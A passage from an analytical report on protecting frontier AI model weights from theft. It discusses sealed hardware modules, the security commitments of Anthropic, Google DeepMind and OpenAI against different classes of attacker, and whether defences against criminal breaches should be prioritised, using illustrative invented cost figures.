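- **Distillation.** A sealed module would not prevent this. It could return less detail, add small random errors or watch for suspicious patterns of requests, but nobody has a general solution.
- **Physical attacks.** A state could open the device or measure its power use and radio emissions. The existing standard for tamper resistance, FIPS 140-3, did not have such attackers explicitly in view. Leading firms estimate that better protection would take 18 months to four years to develop.
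- **Keys and updates.** Somebody has to hold the keys that prove a module is genuine, and engineers have to be able to fix its software without creating a way in.
- **Speed.** The agenda suggests a target of less than 10% lost performance.

The complete module is probably several years away. It also would not protect weights before they enter it, so a thief could still steal them from the machines that trained the model. This gap matters less for a vendor breach, because a developer could send each host a sealed module, or encrypted weights that only such a module could decrypt. R would then be high for the host's staff, who could touch the device, but E would be close to zero unless they could break its security.

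### What the developers promise

Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards covered criminal gangs, terrorists, political hackers, corporate spies, "basic" insiders and untargeted attacks by state-sponsored groups. These correspond roughly to RAND's first three classes of attacker, without the best-placed insiders. The safeguards excluded nation-states, other attackers of similar skill, and insiders who were sophisticated or working for a state. Earlier that month, Anthropic had widened the exclusion for insiders, which previously covered only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

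Anthropic's safeguards extended to vendors. The threats it considered included attacks on software suppliers and cloud providers, and it required outside firms that host its models to have controls equivalent to its own, including limits on each person's access, activity logs, protection against insiders and an approval process.

It is less clear whether they covered a corrupt administrator at one of those firms. Anthropic defines a basic insider as one without access to systems that process weights. If "insider" includes people at other companies, an administrator with that access would be excluded. If it doesn't, the administrator might still count as part of a supplier attack. Such an administrator would be especially useful for a thief to bribe, so a developer should say which category they belong in.

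Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version of 8 July 2026) promises to maintain or improve these protections but doesn't guarantee that they will hold against attackers who keep adapting. For models that could replace scarce weapons experts or automate the work of top research teams, it recommends security close to RAND's level 4, which should stop a standard state operation. Anthropic presents this as a recommendation for the whole industry and says it cannot commit to it alone. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, notes that the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place. Anthropic argues that pausing alone would let less careful developers take the lead.

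Anthropic (2026) sets more specific goals in a public roadmap. It aims to complete a "strong majority" of an unpublished list of security improvements by July 2027, and to move towards monitoring all its internal AI development by January 2027. In October 2026 it added goals for physical security as it builds its own data centres. Owning a data centre removes one outside firm that could expose the weights, but makes the developer responsible for the building's physical security.

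Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) also uses RAND's levels. For models that could greatly help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, it recommends "level 2+", which is RAND's level 2 plus protection against insiders and well-resourced groups outside government. It says states might want a model with strong hacking abilities, but that stronger security would probably slow innovation too much. It recommends level 3 for models that substantially speed up AI research, and level 4 for those that could fully automate it, provided the whole field does the same.

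Google DeepMind can also accept weaker security than it recommends, for example if that security matches what other developers apply to similar models. An outside assessment, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes level 2+ but criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement. The description of the levels includes background checks for people with sensitive access but no separate duties for vendors or cloud hosts. Google DeepMind uses Google's own infrastructure, so it probably depends less on outside hosts than Anthropic does.

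OpenAI's policy sets capability thresholds, levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI has also called for chipmakers to extend confidential computing to AI chips. After the Mixpanel breach, it promised to raise requirements for all its vendors. This covers more firms than a rule for hosts alone, but the promise does not publicly specify which attackers a vendor must be able to stop.

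### Does planning for criminals waste money?

If states are the most likely to steal weights, a developer that models its defences on criminal breaches may spend its money on the wrong threat. It could replace every contractor's password and still lose its model to a recruited employee. The rankings in *AI Security Priorities* partly support this objection. Its experts ranked a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage by states first in importance. They put confidential computing fourth and the secure weight module eighth, so they clearly had strong attackers in mind.

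But neither technology made their top ten for cost-effectiveness, which also accounted for how hard each project would be and how much others were already doing. Basic measures are easier, and they raise a state's costs too, because a state will use a stolen password if one works. Suppose a thief could get the weights by phishing a cloud host's staff for $100,000, recruiting an employee for $2 million or attacking the chips for $20 million. A developer that protects the chips first gains nothing, because the thief will still choose phishing. If it stops the phishing first, the cheapest theft costs $2 million, which is more than the $1 million RAND assumes a crime syndicate can spend but less than the $10 million it assumes for a standard state operation.

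With these invented prices, basic measures should come first, but once they work, spending more on them would do nothing to stop a state. The developer would then need defences against the recruitment of insiders, such as two-person approval, and later against attacks on the chips. Work on the hardware has to start before then, though, because it takes years to develop.

In May 2026, Anthropic delayed a project on isolated networks, which would cut its most sensitive systems off from the internet, and moved the people and money to improving security across the company. It expected the change to make its models safer sooner, and doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. Anthropic knows its own weaknesses better than outsiders do, but it also had a commercial reason to prefer measures that disrupt research less. By October it had built a prototype of the isolated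 systems and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

The objection is strongest when a developer uses the record of criminal breaches to decide which vendors to spend security money on. Thieves of customer data often go through support contractors, so the developer would secure those first. In the invented figures used earlier, halving V at a support contractor reduces the yearly chance of weight theft from 0.08% to 0.04%, while halving it at a cloud host reduces the chance from 4% to 2%. The reduction at the cloud host is 50 times as large and comes from the same kinds of login rules and alerts.
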